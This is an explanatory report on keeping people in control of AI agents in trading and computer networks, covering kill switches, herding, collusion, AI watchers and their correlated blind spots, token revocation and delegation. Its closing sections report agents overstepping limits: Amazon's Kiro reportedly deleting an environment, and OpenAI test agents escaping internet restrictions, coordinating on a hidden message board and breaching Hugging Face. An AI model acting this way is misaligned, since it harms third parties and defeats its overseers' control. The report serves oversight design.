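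One proposal is to hold an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. All orders that arrive within an interval count as simultaneous, so traders have to compete on price rather than speed. Later work on the London Stock Exchange by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) supports the view that traders compete on speed. Races between fast traders typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume in large shares. The study estimated that eliminating these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

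A deliberate delay is a milder remedy. The US exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second so that it can update the prices of some waiting orders before a fast trader can take advantage of the old ones.

Neither design gives a person time to intervene. A tenth of a second is less than half the time a person needs to press a button in response to a signal. Frequent auctions could, however, give automatic checks a moment to add up all the orders in a batch before any of them trades. An auction every half hour would let a person step in, but the agent with £8 million of shares might then wait half an hour for its hedge. Slower exchanges also have to compete with faster ones. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches, most recently every five seconds, until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020, so the design is workable but may not last.

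### What can people undo afterwards?

Exchanges can cancel a completed trade, but generally only when its price was obviously wrong. Under US rules, a firm normally has 30 minutes to request a review, and a trade inside the price bands usually stands even if the firm sent the order by mistake. After Knight Capital's faulty server traded 154 stocks in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of them, where the price had moved by 30% or more.

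Strict limits on cancelling trades can seem harsh, but they protect the people on the other side. For example, a pension fund might buy shares from a malfunctioning agent at a fair price and sell them to someone else a minute later. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, the pension fund has sold shares that it doesn't own. If exchanges cancelled trades more freely, careless firms could pass their losses to others, and nobody could rely on a trade until the period for objections had passed.

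Cancelling trades can create the problem from the hedging example. NYSE's options markets nullify any trade made after a market-wide halt begins. In March 2020, some options exchanges reacted slightly too late to the halt messages, and about 5,000 options trades were nullified across the four days. A firm that had bought one of those options as a hedge believed for a while that it was protected when it wasn't. Its agent would need to process the cancellation message and add the risk back to its records.

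Transfers on a blockchain are even harder to reverse, because many independent computers maintain the ledger and there is usually no operator who can correct an entry. If an agent sends tokens to the wrong address, the only ordinary remedy is to ask the recipient to return them. Blockchains can also store programs called smart contracts, which move assets automatically when their conditions are met.

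People can stop a smart contract if its programmers included a way to pause it. Without one, a known fault may continue for days. In September 2021, a faulty update to Compound, a lending service built on smart contracts, began paying some users far too many tokens. Its founder said that no administrator could switch off the payments and that any correction had to go through a seven-day voting process. A pause function would have helped, but anyone who holds the key that controls it, including a thief, can freeze everyone's money.

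Some blockchain transfers can be frozen or reversed. Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can often freeze them at a particular address if they hear of a theft before the thief exchanges the tokens for something else. In 2016, after an attacker took about a third of the money in The DAO, an investment fund, most users of the Ethereum blockchain adopted a new version of the ledger that returned the money. A minority refused and kept the old version running. A firm whose agent mistypes an address can't expect a blockchain's users to rewrite the ledger for it. It would do better to hold large transfers for an hour before sending them, so that a person can cancel them.

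### The EU's rule on stoppable smart contracts

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act requires "safe termination and interruption" for some smart contracts. The vendor must ensure that somebody can stop transactions from continuing to execute, and the contract must include internal functions that can reset, stop or interrupt it. If the contract has to be shut down, it must also be possible to archive its data and code so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

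The article applies only to smart contracts that carry out agreements to make data available, such as a contract that releases readings from a factory's machines once the customer has paid. It does not cover contracts that only trade or lend tokens.

Article 36 is still in force, but the European Commission has proposed deleting it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 29 May, kept the deletion on the grounds that terms such as "robustness" are unclear and that a stop mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can change. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), a non-binding text by the Italian member Brando Benifei, opposes the deletion because it would remove a minimum safeguard that keeps these contracts controllable.

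The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that its member governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations can begin only once Parliament has adopted its own position, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a 24 November summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

Vendors can't easily comply with a rule whose key terms nobody has defined. But an unchangeable ledger is a poor reason to drop the requirement altogether, because programmers can add a pause function before they publish a contract. Pausing the contract stops it from making new entries and leaves past ones unchanged.

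### Testing a stop

Exchanges rehearse the market-wide halts. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminds certain member firms that they must join at least one industry-wide test a year, and announces one for Saturday 11 April. When NYSE first applied to make the circuit breaker rules permanent, the SEC held up the application partly because it didn't oblige the exchange to take part in tests. The final rules require the exchange to take part, member firms in a test to report any message their systems couldn't process, and the exchanges to submit an analysis within six months of any real halt.

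For a single agent, a test at a quiet moment proves very little. The firm in the hedging example should stop its agent in a test environment just after it has bought shares and before it has hedged them. It could repeat the exercise with the connection to the broker cut, with a false position in the agent's records, and on a day when the usual manager is away. Each time it would record:

- how long it took from the first faulty order to the last one;
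- how many orders traded after somebody pulled the switch;
- how large a position was left without a hedge, and for how long;
- whether the firm's figures agreed with the broker's.

The restart needs a test as well. An agent that resumes with its old plan in memory may try to buy the last £2 million of shares an hour late, at a different price. Before it restarts, somebody should know why it stopped, resolve any discrepancy in its recorded position and clear the unfinished plan. Setting much lower limits for the first day is a simple way to reduce losses if a problem remains.

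### What a false alarm costs

A firm that never stops its agent by mistake has probably set its alarms too loosely. Let *C* be the cost of an unnecessary stop and *L* the extra loss from ignoring a real fault. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is genuine, stopping is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If an unnecessary stop costs £5,000 in delay and staff time, and a missed fault costs £200,000, the firm should stop whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 2.4%. Suppose an alarm catches every fault but goes off eleven times in two years, and only one of those is a real fault. Each alarm then has about a 9% chance of being real, so the firm should still stop every time.

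The same alarm no longer justifies a stop if the stop is clumsy. If stopping often leaves a large position without a hedge, and the firm values that risk and the cost of clearing it up at £25,000, *C* rises to £30,000 and the required probability to 13%. A cleaner stop therefore lets the firm act on weaker evidence. The formula also omits the effect of false alarms on a manager, who may dismiss the eleventh alarm after seeing ten false ones. An automatic stop avoids this problem and lets her concentrate on the decision to restart.

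False alarms do much more harm when they stop everybody. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the service that publishes US price bands led to pauses in about 40 shares, and the screen price of one class of Berkshire Hathaway shares fell by more than 99%. The safety mechanism itself had failed, and traders in those shares had done nothing to cause the failure. NYSE cancelled the mistaken trades.

An outdated threshold can also cause a needless halt. The first US market-wide circuit breakers, approved in 1988, were set to halt trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12% and 19%. Share prices rose so much that by July 1996 the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. The SEC approved higher thresholds in early 1997, but in October a fall of about 4.5% still halted the market for half an hour. Prices fell again when it reopened, and reached the second threshold. The industry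 decided that neither fall had justified a halt, and the exchanges switched to percentages the following year. A fund that sets its agent's loss limit in pounds could have the same problem as it grows. It could avoid this by making the limit a percentage of the fund or requiring someone to review it by a fixed date.

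## What happens when many agents react together?

An agent can help cause a crash even if its firm has given it sensible limits and a well-tested way to stop it. Those controls cover at most one firm's agents, but a share's price depends on everyone who trades it, and no single firm sees or controls all of that trading.

### A hundred obedient agents

Suppose 100 funds each run an agent with the limits worked out earlier for the £500 million fund. Each agent may sell up to £10 million of shares without asking anyone, at no more than £500,000 a minute. It decides at noon whether to sell, and sells on one day in twenty. Buyers can absorb £10 million a minute, the most that 20 agents can sell at once, without the price moving much.

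Suppose each of 100 agents sells on 5% of days and never breaks a limit. If the agents decide independently, about five sell on a typical day, and more than 20 would sell together roughly once in 50 million days. But if all 100 use the same model, read the same news and always reach the same decision, they all sell together on one day in twenty. A test of any single agent gives the same result in both cases.

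When all 100 agents sell, they offer £50 million of shares a minute, five times what buyers can absorb. After 20 minutes, every agent has reached its cap and together they have sold £1 billion, £800 million more than the market could comfortably absorb. If each £100 million of excess lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by 8%.

The fall also means that a mistaken sale can cost more than the fund assumed when it chose its cap, which was at most 2%, or £200,000. An agent that sells steadily through an 8% fall gets on average 4% less than the starting price. If the price recovers before the fund buys back, the mistake costs about £400,000.

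Decisions that each pass a check can still add up to an unacceptable result. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, a 2026 paper by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the bank Santander, shows this with an imagined example in which agents score loan applicants and deduct points for uncertainty. To use invented numbers, suppose two equally creditworthy applicants both deserve 70 points and the pass mark is 60. The one with a long credit history loses 5 points and is approved, while the one with a short history loses 15 and is rejected. Every decision passes a check that people with equal final scores get equal treatment, yet the lender turns away many good applicants with short histories. The researchers rightly call the result modest, since it doesn't show how often this happens.

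### Shared models and shared data

How much real agents resemble each other is an empirical question. Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, raised this question in November about traders who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

Using different vendors may not help much. Wang and Saxena, whose review of academic trading agents also covers research on correlated decisions, cite findings that models' errors are correlated with each other and that the share-price predictions of eight language models move together. In another study they cite, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for the value of *n* equally good forecasts with an average correlation of *ρ* is

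*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten forecasters, an effective number of 1.4 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, here about 1.5, so a thousand such forecasters would provide hardly more independent judgement than ten. These forecasters all had the same kind of training, and trading agents with different jobs might be less alike.

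Shared prompts can also push agents toward the same actions, as they did with trading agents in a stress test that Wang and Saxena cite. This is a concern if thousands of people download one popular design and keep its default prompts. Wang and Saxena also cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced a share together, and the more capable models acted more alike. If that pattern holds generally, a market could become more prone to herding as its agents improve.

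### When a fall causes more selling

Agents don't have to share a model to fall into step, because they all see the same price. Many have a rule to sell after a loss. Suppose a 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further *f* per cent, which trigger further sales, and so on. An initial fall of *d* then grows to

*d* + *fd* + *f*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *f*)

If *f* is one half, the total fall is twice the initial fall. If *f* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until the agents reach their caps, run out of shares or are stopped by a trading halt.

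Buyers can disappear at the same time. Much of the buying in a fast market comes from market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A careful market maker limits how many shares its agent may hold and tells it to withdraw when prices move unusually fast. If all the market makers withdraw at once, that buying stops. Suppose this halves what buyers in the example can absorb, to £5 million a minute, and doubles the effect of each excess sale on the price. The excess grows to £900 million and the fall to 18%. Every market maker has followed a prudent rule, and an emergency stop at any of them would also have removed its buying.

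Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sees the same danger for deposits, which agents could move faster than banks can respond. The committee reportedly thinks this could happen even if every agent does exactly what its owner intended.

### Collusion without an agreement

Jonathan Hall, an external member of that committee, warned in November that trading agents could also collude, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. People who collude normally have to agree on a price, but programs that learn by trial and error may arrive at a similar result without exchanging a message.

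In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed this with competing sellers that used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running score for each action and gradually favours those that have earned the most. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the others, the rest cut their prices for a while and then returned to the high ones. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found a similar pattern among simulated traders. Some learned to punish aggressive trading, while others all learned the same wrong lesson, that aggressive trading is unprofitable.

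Both studies gave their programs many rounds of practice in a stable environment, which real markets rarely provide. But if the same behavior did arise in a real market, a manager who inspected her own agent's orders would find nothing to object to, and she might welcome the profits. Only someone who could compare several firms' agents could notice it.

### What simulated markets have found

Wang and Saxena directly tested the harm herding causes. They first recorded how three language models traded one position in response to news and falling prices, then put hundreds of agents that decided the same way into a simulated market.

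A single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Another treatment had no attacker and began with a crash about as large as the one in 2010. With 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell, the crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. In the formula above, this is equivalent to each percentage point of decline causing nearly half a point more.

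The pause that US exchanges apply to individual large shares did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. It takes 15 seconds to trigger, so it can miss a shorter crash. Combining an automatic freeze that didn't wait for the language model with hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects, and this result held across 15 variations in the settings.

This seems to contradict the example of the hundred obedient agents, in which individual limits failed. The two cases probably differ in how much selling the limits permit in total. Limits on each agent protect the market if that total is small compared with what buyers can absorb, and no firm can ensure that alone.

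In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a study connected with the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found that the type of AI matters. They had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Investors might leave because the economy was weak, or because they expected others to leave first, as in a bank run. They ran the game at different levels of economic strength, with Q-learning investors in one version and language models in the other.

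The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the economy was strong and they had no good reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". An investor that loses money by staying in the fund stops staying, so it never learns that staying would usually have paid off. The language models never withdrew when the economy was strong. When its strength was intermediate, some left and others stayed. According to Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, this was because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. This disagreement made a complete run less likely and the outcome harder to predict.

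Other evidence suggests that herding isn't inevitable. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory herding experiments, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their private information and followed the crowd less than people had, though instructions that stressed profit could lead them to herd. Agents with their own information may therefore be safer than agents that all rely on the same news feed.

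Mixing models helps only when they respond differently. All three of Wang and Saxena's models sold their whole position in response to the fake Emulex press release, so a market that mixed them would have been no safer than a market with only one. Nobody knows in advance which false reports will mislead every model.

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced in June that the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank would build a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The project will compare their decisions with those of rule-based managers under controlled conditions and look for what makes decisions more or less correlated. BIS has so far published the project's aims but no findings, and Business Quarter describes the work as continuing in late November.

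In a simulated market, researchers can run the same crash with and without a loss limit, which no regulator can do in a real one, and identify the mechanism when the results differ. A simulation can't give the probability of a crash, because that depends on how many agents trade, how much money they control and who is willing to buy from them. A simulation with 400 agents that sell everything at once shows what such agents would do, but real firms may split their orders or hold different positions. *Agent based modeling at central banks* similarly calls models of this kind effective as complementary tools, while acknowledging room for improvement.

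Few large firms let agents trade, but Wang and Saxena note that Robinhood, a US broker for retail investors, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. That count doesn't include how much the accounts trade or how many use the same model, and both matter. Small accounts could hardly move the price of a large company's shares, but they might move the price of a small company's shares if they acted together.

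### A stop for the whole market

In her June speech, Breeden suggested using this kind of simulation to explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether markets with agents are resilient enough, and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She raised these as questions for research, although CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* listed the market-wide stop among measures under consideration.

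Exchanges already halt trading when prices fall far enough. A separate stop for AI would be worth having only if it acted earlier or affected fewer traders, which would require several things that don't exist yet.

*An early signal.* One approach is to compare what agents are doing with what they normally do. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose the indicator

*M* = 1 − *D* / ln 2

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. *M* is 1 when behaviour is exactly as expected and 0 when it has nothing in common with expectations. In the example, 5% of the agents normally sell. If 30% sell, *M* is about 0.91, and if all of them do, it is about 0.15. The supervisor could calculate this in the first minute, when the price has barely moved. In one of the researchers' simulations, a monitor of this type raised the alarm before one that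 waited for the forbidden outcome. They had constructed that simulation to illustrate the idea, so it is weak evidence about real markets.

The signal also can't distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct response. If a war breaks out, nearly every agent should sell, and a stop would only delay a necessary price change.

The supervisor would have to know which orders come from agents and which model each agent uses. EU rules already make trading firms record which algorithm made an investment decision, but the record doesn't identify the language model behind the algorithm. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. These reports could reveal common weaknesses, but they would arrive too late to trigger a stop.

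All 100 agents in the example work as designed, so a stop that required proof of a fault would never apply to them. To cover them, the rule would have to refer to their combined effect on the market.

An exchange in London can stop trading only on its own systems, but an agent may also be selling the same company's shares elsewhere in Europe and index futures in Chicago. Halting only some markets could push the selling into those still open. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that Bailey, the Bank's governor, called in November for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing AI models before and after release. Countries would probably find it easier to share test results than to let a foreign regulator halt their markets.

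A supervisor could try to avoid the border problem by asking the company that runs the model to switch it off. This would reach agents in every market at once, except those at firms that run a copy on their own computers. It would also interrupt hospitals and call centres that use the same model, and leave existing orders waiting at the exchanges.

Even with all of this in place, a stop aimed at agents could make a crash worse. Some agents are buyers, and removing them would leave sellers with fewer buyers. Others would have to stop halfway through a hedge. Traders who saw the indicator dropping might rush to sell before the stop, as some do before ordinary halts. A firm could also avoid the rule by describing its agent as a conventional program.

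Breeden spoke of limiting trading as well as stopping it, and a limit would be better in the example. If every agent had to slow down from £500,000 to £100,000 a minute, their combined sales would drop to £10 million a minute, exactly what the buyers can absorb. The full £1 billion would take an hour and 40 minutes, long enough for people to find out why everyone is selling. Agents that were buying or completing a hedge could carry on at full speed. The supervisor would still need the data and the authority, but a false alarm would only delay some trades.

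The Bank of England has become more concerned over the past year but has not announced a market-wide stop. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In April 2026 the Bank told MPs that its tests would focus on herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). On 30 September, Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026) reported that the governor had called for a kill switch, which could mean a switch for one model, one firm or a whole market. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, stated that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, the committee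 still considers agents' use in systemically important functions to be limited and wants safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority. That account mentions no decision on a market-wide stop.

### Machines that watch machines

Nobody could calculate the indicator for 100 funds by hand, so any early warning would have to be automatic. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an economy in which agents trade mainly with each other needs guardrails in place beforehand, because people often can't oversee such agents in real time. It proposes layered oversight, in which AI systems monitor transactions at machine speed and people handle the cases those systems escalate.

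They also suggest separating agent markets from the rest of the economy, perhaps with their own currency. People could then concentrate on monitoring the points where that currency is exchanged for ordinary money. This might suit agents that buy computing time from each other. It would be less useful for shares, because agents and pension funds trade the same ones.

In the example, the layers could work well. An automatic watcher adds up the sales of all 100 agents, detects the indicator's drop in the first minute, slows all the agents down and alerts a duty officer. She then has over an hour and a half to decide whether to restore the normal speed or halt trading. The watcher has to slow the agents without waiting for her approval. If she took 20 minutes to respond, the sales would be over by then.

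The arrangement depends on the watcher noticing problems that the traders miss. Suppose a watcher overlooks 10% of faults. Two watchers with independent errors would both overlook only 1%. In general, if each misses a fraction *p* and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With the correlation of 0.68 implied by the ten forecasters, this is about 7%, so the second watcher catches less than a third of the failures that the first misses.

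A watcher built on the same model as the traders could be worse than this suggests, because it would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. All three of Wang and Saxena's models sold on the fake Emulex press release. If one of them had been checking whether those sales were reasonable, it would quite possibly have approved them, and the duty officer would have received no alert. An attacker could also plant text that reaches both the traders and the watcher through the same news feed. Central banks would have the same problem if they adopted Breeden's suggestion of monitoring markets with agentic AI and a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the financial system, and built both on the models that the traders use.

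De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list conditions under which they expect monitoring a whole group of agents to work. Every important action has to pass through a point where the system can block it, the harm has to be measurable as a statistic, and the monitor has to respond before the damage is done. They say their design should be narrowed or rejected where these conditions fail. Collusion is much harder to measure than total sales per minute, since nobody knows exactly what the competitive price would have been.

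People don't see each sale, but they still have limited control over the result because they choose what the AI watcher measures, when it must act, and whether trading resumes. That control is weak if everything they know about the market comes from the watcher. So the mechanism that slows the agents down should use simple arithmetic on the exchanges' order records, without a language model, and should work whether or not the watcher has raised an alarm. More sophisticated AI could also look for subtler patterns, such as signs of collusion.

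The supervisor also needs to find out what the watcher misses. She could stage a wave of selling in a test market, started by a false report that the watcher hasn't seen before, and measure how long the watcher takes to respond. She could also have people examine the orders directly on a few quiet days picked at random each month, since the watcher will not escalate a fault that it shares with the traders.

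## How can people control agents in computer networks?

Computer networks have no equivalent of the exchange that a share order must reach before it can do harm, so people can't rely on a few places to stop an agent. A medium-sized company might keep its files with a cloud provider, run its payroll through another firm's website and have 300 laptops that connect from people's homes. Each of these has its own controls, and nobody can halt all of them at once. The identity system comes closest to a central control, but other services don't always check it before granting access.

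Access also spreads between machines in a way that trading authority usually doesn't. Systems recognise a person or program by a credential, such as a password, a key or a token (a digital pass, usually with an expiry time). A copied credential generally works for whoever holds it, and the first machine it opens may store credentials for several others. An intruder, or an agent that goes beyond its task, can therefore collect permissions that nobody decided to give it.

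Finally, a security agent can disrupt the network it defends. If it wrongly disconnects the server that takes card payments, no customer can pay by card, whereas a pre-trade control that rejects a good order makes only one firm miss a trade.

### Should the agent act first or ask first?

Suppose the hypothetical network agent that earlier disabled a payroll account at three in the morning receives two alerts, one about an employee's laptop and one about the company's payment server. Each machine seems to be sending files to an intruder. One in ten such alerts is genuine, and the person on call always decides correctly but takes 20 minutes to do so.

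Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *w* the loss for each minute that a real intrusion continues, *t* the time the person needs, and *C* the cost of disconnecting a machine for no reason. Waiting for the person costs *p* × *w* × *t* on average. Acting at once costs (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the disconnection is needless only if the alert is false. The agent should therefore act without asking when

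*p* > *C* / (*C* + *wt*)

As before, *p* is the probability that the alert is genuine and *C* is the loss from a needless stop. *w* is the loss for each minute that a real intrusion continues, and *t* is the number of minutes the person needs. The average loss is *p* × *w* × *t* from waiting and (1 − *p*) × *C* from acting at once.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per minute from a real intrusion | £500 | £5,000 |
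| Cost of a needless disconnection | £100 | £90,000 |
| Average cost of waiting 20 minutes | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Average cost of acting at once | £90 | £81,000 |
| Act without asking if *p* is above | 1% | 47% |

With *p* at 10%, the agent should disconnect the laptop immediately and ask about the server. The company can also make asking cheaper. If the person on call decided in five minutes, waiting would cost an average of £2,500 for the server instead of £10,000. The agent may also have a milder option, such as blocking the server's connection to the one unfamiliar address while the server goes on taking payments. That works if the server doesn't need the address, but in the payroll example the address might have belonged to the bank.

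An agent allowed to disconnect one laptop shouldn't automatically be allowed to disconnect all 300. An attacker who understood the agent could set off false alarms to make it shut the company down. A limit of, say, five machines an hour without approval would prevent this, as cumulative limits do for a trading agent.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The simplest control is *least access*, giving the agent only the permissions its job needs. The network agent has to disable employees' accounts, but it doesn't need to create accounts, read the payroll files themselves or disable the accounts of the administrators who supervise it.

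In spring 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and let the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. The US standards agency NIST was at an earlier stage in February 2026, when it published a concept paper mainly to ask for comments on how to identify agents and authorise their actions.

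Least access is hard to maintain because nobody complains when an agent keeps a permission it no longer needs. An agent that helped move a company's e-mail to a new provider may still be able to read everyone's e-mail a year later.

*Short-lived credentials* deal with part of this problem. If the agent's token expires every 15 minutes and a separate system has to renew it, an administrator can end the agent's access by stopping the renewals, even without knowing where every copy of the token is. Rosenbacke and colleagues list an older version of this idea among their precedents for controlling agents, a lever that stops the train if the driver lets go. Short-lived credentials don't provide this control if the agent can renew its own token. If the renewal system breaks down, the agent also loses access, and the company loses the agent's protection.

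### Staged changes and the CrowdStrike update

A person or agent that changes settings on many machines can *stage* the change by applying it to a few first and waiting to see whether they still work. The best-known example of the harm an unstaged change can do did not involve an AI agent. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike says it released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed.

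CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Computers that already had the file crashed each time they started and couldn't stay on long enough to fetch a corrected version. In many cases somebody had to go to the machine, start it in a recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they needed its recovery key first. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the error.

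If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced staged releases for this type of update. But staging leaves the remaining machines unrepaired for longer, and Breeden warned in her June speech that attackers can study a newly released repair to find the weakness it fixes. For an urgent repair, a company might reasonably wait ten minutes between stages instead of a day.

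*Automatic rollback* restores the old settings if a change goes wrong. Some network routers have had a version of this for years. After an engineer makes a change, the router restores the old settings unless she confirms the new ones within a set time, often ten minutes. This works even if the change has cut off her connection to the router.

If a security agent blocks a real thief and nobody confirms the block within ten minutes, a timed rollback lets the thief back in. It would be better to trigger the rollback on evidence of harm, such as a sudden drop in completed payments. Rollback also restores only what the system saved beforehand, so it can bring back a saved firewall rule but not a deleted database that nobody had copied.

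### Who caused Amazon's outage?

Some outages now involve AI agents, and the operator may not accept that the agent was the cause. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a service at Amazon's cloud business had been down for 13 hours the previous December. According to people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

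Amazon publicly disputed this account. It blamed the interruption on user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It also stressed that the outage was small, affecting only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

The two accounts are compatible, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent, if the newspaper's sources are right, chose it. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the live environment, although many engineers would probably have hesitated. The case is relevant to human control even on Amazon's account, since deciding what an agent may delete is one of the main ways to control it. After the outage, Amazon required a second person's review for access to live systems, which is a sensible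 precaution on either account.

### Logs, revocation and working by hand

To find out what an agent did, people need *separate logs*, records kept on a system where the agent can add entries but can't change or delete them. The network agent's own summary of its night's work is useful, but it may omit what went wrong. The log should also use different credentials from the network, so that an agent that gains control of the network doesn't also gain control of the log.

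*Revocation* means withdrawing an agent's access so that its later requests fail. In the simplest case, an administrator only has to disable the agent's account.

Disabling an agent's account often doesn't cut off its access immediately, because many services check only a token's digital signature and expiry time, not whether the identity system still considers it valid. This is quick, and it lets people keep working when the identity system is down. But if the agent received a one-hour token at 3:00 and an administrator disabled its account at 3:05, some services will keep accepting the token until 4:00. Other services do check with the identity system but then store the answer and reuse it for a while, which is called caching and causes a shorter delay.

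Delegation adds to the delay. Suppose the network agent asks a second agent to search all 300 laptops for signs of the same intruder, and the second agent divides the work among ten others. Each has its own token, so disabling the first agent leaves eleven running. If an agent can give its successor a new one-hour token just before its own expires, the chain can go on indefinitely despite the short lifetime of each token.

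The company can require every delegated token to expire no later than the one it came from. It can also mark all the tokens for a task with the same task number, so that an administrator can cancel the task without finding each agent. Services would then have to check a list of cancelled tasks, which brings back the delay that signatures were meant to avoid. A fair compromise might be for services to check the list only before serious actions, such as deleting data or creating an account.

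The last control is a *manual fallback*, a way for people to do essential work without the agent. If the company disconnects its network agent during an attack, its staff need to know how to block traffic by hand and have an emergency account that works when the identity system is down. Breeden asked whether important finance firms should also have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly on empty machines. She also mentioned Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme as a model for letting one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

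In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published principles for using AI in facilities such as power stations and waterworks. The agencies advise operators to make sure that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations, and to keep people responsible for safety.

Like an emergency stop at a trading firm, a fallback may not work if nobody has tested it. The company could switch its agent off for one announced afternoon every few months and check whether staff can still isolate a laptop and restore a blocked account. The network would be somewhat less secure that afternoon, so the company should choose a day when its most experienced people are in the office.

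### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

The most serious agent incident of 2026 tested several of these controls. In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The research model took most of the actions in the incident that followed.

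The agents got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for material that would help them pass the tests. The intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

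No person could have followed those actions one by one. But OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for more than six weeks, and the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August lets readers compare what they knew with what they did.

| Date | What staff could see | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board in June |
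| 27 June | An alert led responders to a security test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared service had failed, and someone had taken it over with administrator rights | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests that day |
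| 20 July | Credentials the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

Some people in the company had information that didn't reach those who needed it. The staff who responded to the alert on 27 June had already connected it to a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. Staff seem to have treated the takeover mainly as a software flaw, which they repaired and reported to the product's developer. By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

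Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July in its report all came on weekends, including the Independence Day weekend. Fewer senior people were probably at work then, which may partly explain the delay.

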